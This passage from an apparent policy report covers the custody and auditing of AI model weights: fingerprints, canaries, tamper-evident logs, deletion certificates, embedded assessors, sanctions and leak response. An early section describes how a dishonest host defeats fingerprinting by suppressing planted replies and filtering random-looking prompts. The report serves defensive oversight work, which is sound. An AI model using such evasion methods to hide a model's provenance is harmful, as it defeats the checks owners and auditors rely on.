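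Comparing two models' answers has exposed copying before. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Llama3-V, a 2024 model derived from another team's work without proper credit. Its developers withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' behaviour.

A thief might fine-tune a stolen model to erase its fingerprints. *iSeal* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and count how many fingerprints still work. The designers of many schemes report that their fingerprints survive such training. But Nasery and colleagues point out that most of these tests simulate an ordinary user rather than a thief trying to avoid detection.

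Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a dishonest host would. The host has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but does not know the secret prompts and wants the model to stay useful to customers. The attacks stopped every fingerprint from working in eight of the schemes, and stopped 94% and 65% of them in the other two.

In one attack, the host's software discards the most probable words at the start of an answer so that the planted reply does not appear. To preserve the quality of other answers, it does this only where the model gives those words unusually high probability. An owner can respond by accepting the planted reply anywhere in the answer, but looser matching makes false accusations more likely. Another attack rejects prompts that look like random text, as many fingerprint prompts do.

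### Canaries that trace a leak

Canaries, the invented records that researchers plant to measure memorisation, can also help identify which copy leaked. Suppose an agency invents ten agents' names and trains each contractor's copy on a different selection of them. Each name is either present or absent, so ten names can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. If a copy leaks, the auditor ranks each name against invented names that no copy trained on, to see which of the ten the leaked model has learned.

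In practice the agency would need more than ten names, because further training could weaken some of them. Two dishonest contractors could also compare their copies and try to remove the differences. The agency should keep a restricted register of the invented agents so that nobody mistakes one for a real source.

Canaries and fingerprints would be of little use if a foreign intelligence service stole the model and ran it on a closed network, where the owner could not query or examine it. They are more useful against commercial hosts, careless partners and public leaks like that of Miqu.

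### Logs and training records

Access logs record who opened or moved the weights file, and query logs record users' questions and the model's answers. To make tampering evident, software can link each entry to the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the custodian sends the newest hash to an outside auditor each day, the auditor can detect whether an administrator has rewritten last month's entries.

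Linking log entries does not reveal events that the software never recorded. An administrator who copies weights from memory with an unmonitored tool may leave no entry. Logs also identify accounts and badges rather than the people using them. According to Ding's indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

Someone also has to read the logs. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The indictment indicates that Google discovered these uploads only around the end of 2023, when it searched his network history.

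The auditor also needs a training record for each model, with hashes of the base model, every training document and the finished weights, plus the software and settings. The custodian can combine the documents' hashes in pairs and repeat the process on the results until one hash remains. If that hash is deposited with the auditor, the custodian can later prove that a report was in a training set of a million by disclosing the report and about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A hospital could show an inspector that one patient's record was in the training set without revealing the others.

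This does not prove that the model trained only on the listed documents. A cleared auditor could repeat part of the training from one saved copy and check that the result closely matches the next saved copy, though it may not match exactly because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently between runs. The auditor could also run a membership test on a report that should not have been in the training set. A positive result would be evidence that the record is incomplete, but a negative one would prove little.

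### What a deletion certificate is worth

An auditor can watch a technician shred a drive but can't confirm that nobody copied it beforehand. A custodian that has hidden a copy on a machine the auditor doesn't know about can present the same inventory, logs and shredded drives as one that has deleted everything.

A company's assurance that it has deleted data can be unreliable. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about millions of Facebook users. Facebook asked the company to delete the data and received certifications that it had done so. In March 2018, news organisations reported that some of the data still existed.

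A certificate of deletion doesn't prove that anything was deleted, but it gives whoever signs it a legal reason to look for old backups first. GSA's standard contract clause requires vendors to certify deletion in writing, and a vendor that knowingly signed a false certificate could face a fraud claim.

A certificate of destruction is stronger evidence if it names the person who searched for copies and lists every drive, backup, training checkpoint and derived model that the custodian destroyed, including those held by subcontractors. The evidence is strongest if the weights have never existed unencrypted outside a secure enclave, because destroying the key is then enough and the auditor has to trust only the enclave and the key records.

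### Official auditors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects most American companies with classified contracts. The regulation 32 CFR part 117 also requires these companies to inspect themselves at least once a year. DCSA's inspectors have clearances and experience with classified computers. But the regulation does not mention model weights, so an inspector could confirm that a host guards its machines properly without asking how many copies of a model it has made.

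When an agency holds the weights itself, its inspector general is the natural auditor. Inspectors general have broad rights to see their agencies' records, and they report to both Congress and the agency head. But their independence has limits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

European data protection authorities can enter an organisation's premises and demand access to the personal data it processes, which should include weights that contain such data. These powers generally do not extend to intelligence agencies.

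### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

AI companies have recently begun to let outside researchers work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from the evaluator METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that the six members have company equipment and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

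In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report because the missing information could help competitors. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An audit of a classified model would be even harder to verify, because almost all the evidence would be secret.

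OpenAI started a narrower programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can receive source code, training data and model checkpoints (weights saved during training) if their work requires it, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

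Apollo's project is longer and has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a conclusion on some of its main questions.

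Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx explains that employees can point out what assessors have missed. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

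These terms are still better than some earlier ones. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, as it disclosed at the time (METR, 2026).

The assessors mostly study how models behave and whether safeguards work, not how many copies of the weights exist. They also cannot examine a model trained on classified data unless the government clears them and agrees that they need to know its contents, and an AI company cannot grant either approval.

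| Auditor | Access to the weights | Right to publish | Access to a classified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA inspectors | Can inspect a contractor's sites and systems | Normally report to the company and the government, not the public | Cleared, but may need admission to particular compartments |
| Inspectors general | Broad right to their own agency's records | Often publish, without classified details | Have cleared staff, but the heads of some agencies can block an investigation on security grounds |
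| Data protection authorities | Can demand access to personal data and premises | Can publish decisions | Generally no authority over national security work |
| Embedded assessors | Only what the company grants | Can publish, subject to redactions and other limits | None without government clearance and a need to know |

An agency could adapt the embedded approach to custody by stationing a few cleared assessors with the host. They would need access to the logs, the key service and the staff, and the right to report to the agency and congressional oversight committees. They could then publish a short unclassified statement on whether the custodian had given them everything they asked for.

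### Sanctions

Several existing laws could punish a custodian or a thief, but the authorities have seldom applied them to model weights.

| Sanction | Possible consequence | Known use involving weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of facility clearance | No access to classified contracts | None |
| Contract termination | Loss of the work and the payments | None for poor custody; the Pentagon's break with Anthropic concerned permitted uses |
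| False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties | None |
| Espionage Act | Prison | None |
| Atomic Energy Act | Prison, up to life in the worst cases | None |
| Trade-secret law | Up to 10 years in prison per count, or 15 for economic espionage | None in a criminal case; Ding took documents |
| GDPR fines | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None for a leak of weights; regulators have fined AI companies over data collection |
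| Orders to destroy models | Loss of the model | Several since 2021 |

DCSA can suspend the effect of a company's facility clearance until the company fixes a problem, or revoke the clearance. Either step could ruin a company that mainly hosts classified systems. But an agency would probably hesitate to ask for either if its analysts depended on a model that only that company could run.

The False Claims Act is better suited to false statements about custody. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to the government, and Raytheon and a successor company paid $8.4 million in a similar case in 2025. Both cases began with whistleblowers, who can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. This reward could matter a great deal for model weights, because an engineer may be the only person who knows that a supposedly deleted model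 still exists on a backup.

The Espionage Act covers documents, instruments and information relating to national defence. If a model readily reproduces a secret report, prosecutors could argue that the Act covers its weights. This would be harder to argue if extracting the report took months of skilled attacks, because the accused might plausibly deny knowing that the file contained it. A clear classification marking on the file would make that denial less convincing.

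The Atomic Energy Act covers any "document, writing, sketch, photograph, plan, model, instrument" or information that incorporates Restricted Data. Congress presumably meant physical models in 1954, but weights that contained nuclear weapons data could still count as information.

Ding's case shows how hard it can be to prove a link with a foreign government. A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. The judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called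 the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had deliberately colluded with the Chinese government.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing. In October the US government also sanctioned his company and four Chinese investment entities, barring Americans from making significant investments in them.

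In a trade-secret case over weights, the owner would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret, which might be hard for a custodian without an inventory or logs. The information must also have economic value because it is secret. A vendor's unpublished base model clearly meets this requirement, but a list of agents' names may not, so the vendor might have a stronger claim than the agency whose secrets leaked.

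European regulators have imposed large fines for unlawful data collection. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million over its database of faces. Regulators can also order an organisation to erase data and, according to the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models, possibly the model itself.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used that remedy. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models as well as the data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms derived from children's data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete facial recognition models and tell third parties to do the same.

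These orders take away what a company gained from the data, which a fine may not do. But the FTC still has to rely largely on the company's word that no copy remains. It also cannot issue such orders to federal agencies, and it generally has no authority over non-profit organisations, which include many American hospitals.

### After a leak

A custodian that discovers a leak should close the compromised accounts, replace the keys and preserve the logs. It may also have to report the incident within 72 hours, which was the deadline for vendors in GSA's drafts and is normally the GDPR deadline for notifying a regulator of a personal data breach.

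After a model is stolen, the organization that held it should keep one secure copy, even if the contract calls for deletion, because investigators need to test what the thief could learn from it. They can use the training record to identify the sources the model was trained on. They can start with the secrets that are easiest to extract from the model and would do the most harm, but they should not assume that the others are safe.

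Where possible, the owner should change whatever the secrets protect. Staff can replace a password in minutes and a patrol route in days, but moving an agent's family to another country may take months. A navy can't quickly redesign a submarine whose weaknesses have become known, and a hospital can't change a patient's diagnosis. Such permanent secrets are the best candidates to exclude from training.

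People whose information has leaked may also need a warning. The GDPR requires organisations to tell them directly if the risk to them is high, and HIPAA generally requires American healthcare providers to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. An intelligence agency has to be more careful about how it warns its agents, because an unusual message or a sudden journey could expose them.

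The owner can ask websites to remove a leaked file, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. A copyright notice is the usual tool, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. The vendor may have a better claim than the agency, through its base model or software. A removal request can confirm that the file is genuine, so an agency may prefer to have the vendor send the request without mentioning the restricted data.

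Courts may not help much once the press has the material. In 1971 the US Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Removal requests and court orders are useless against a foreign intelligence service that keeps the file to itself, so the owner can only protect the people and operations that the model might reveal.
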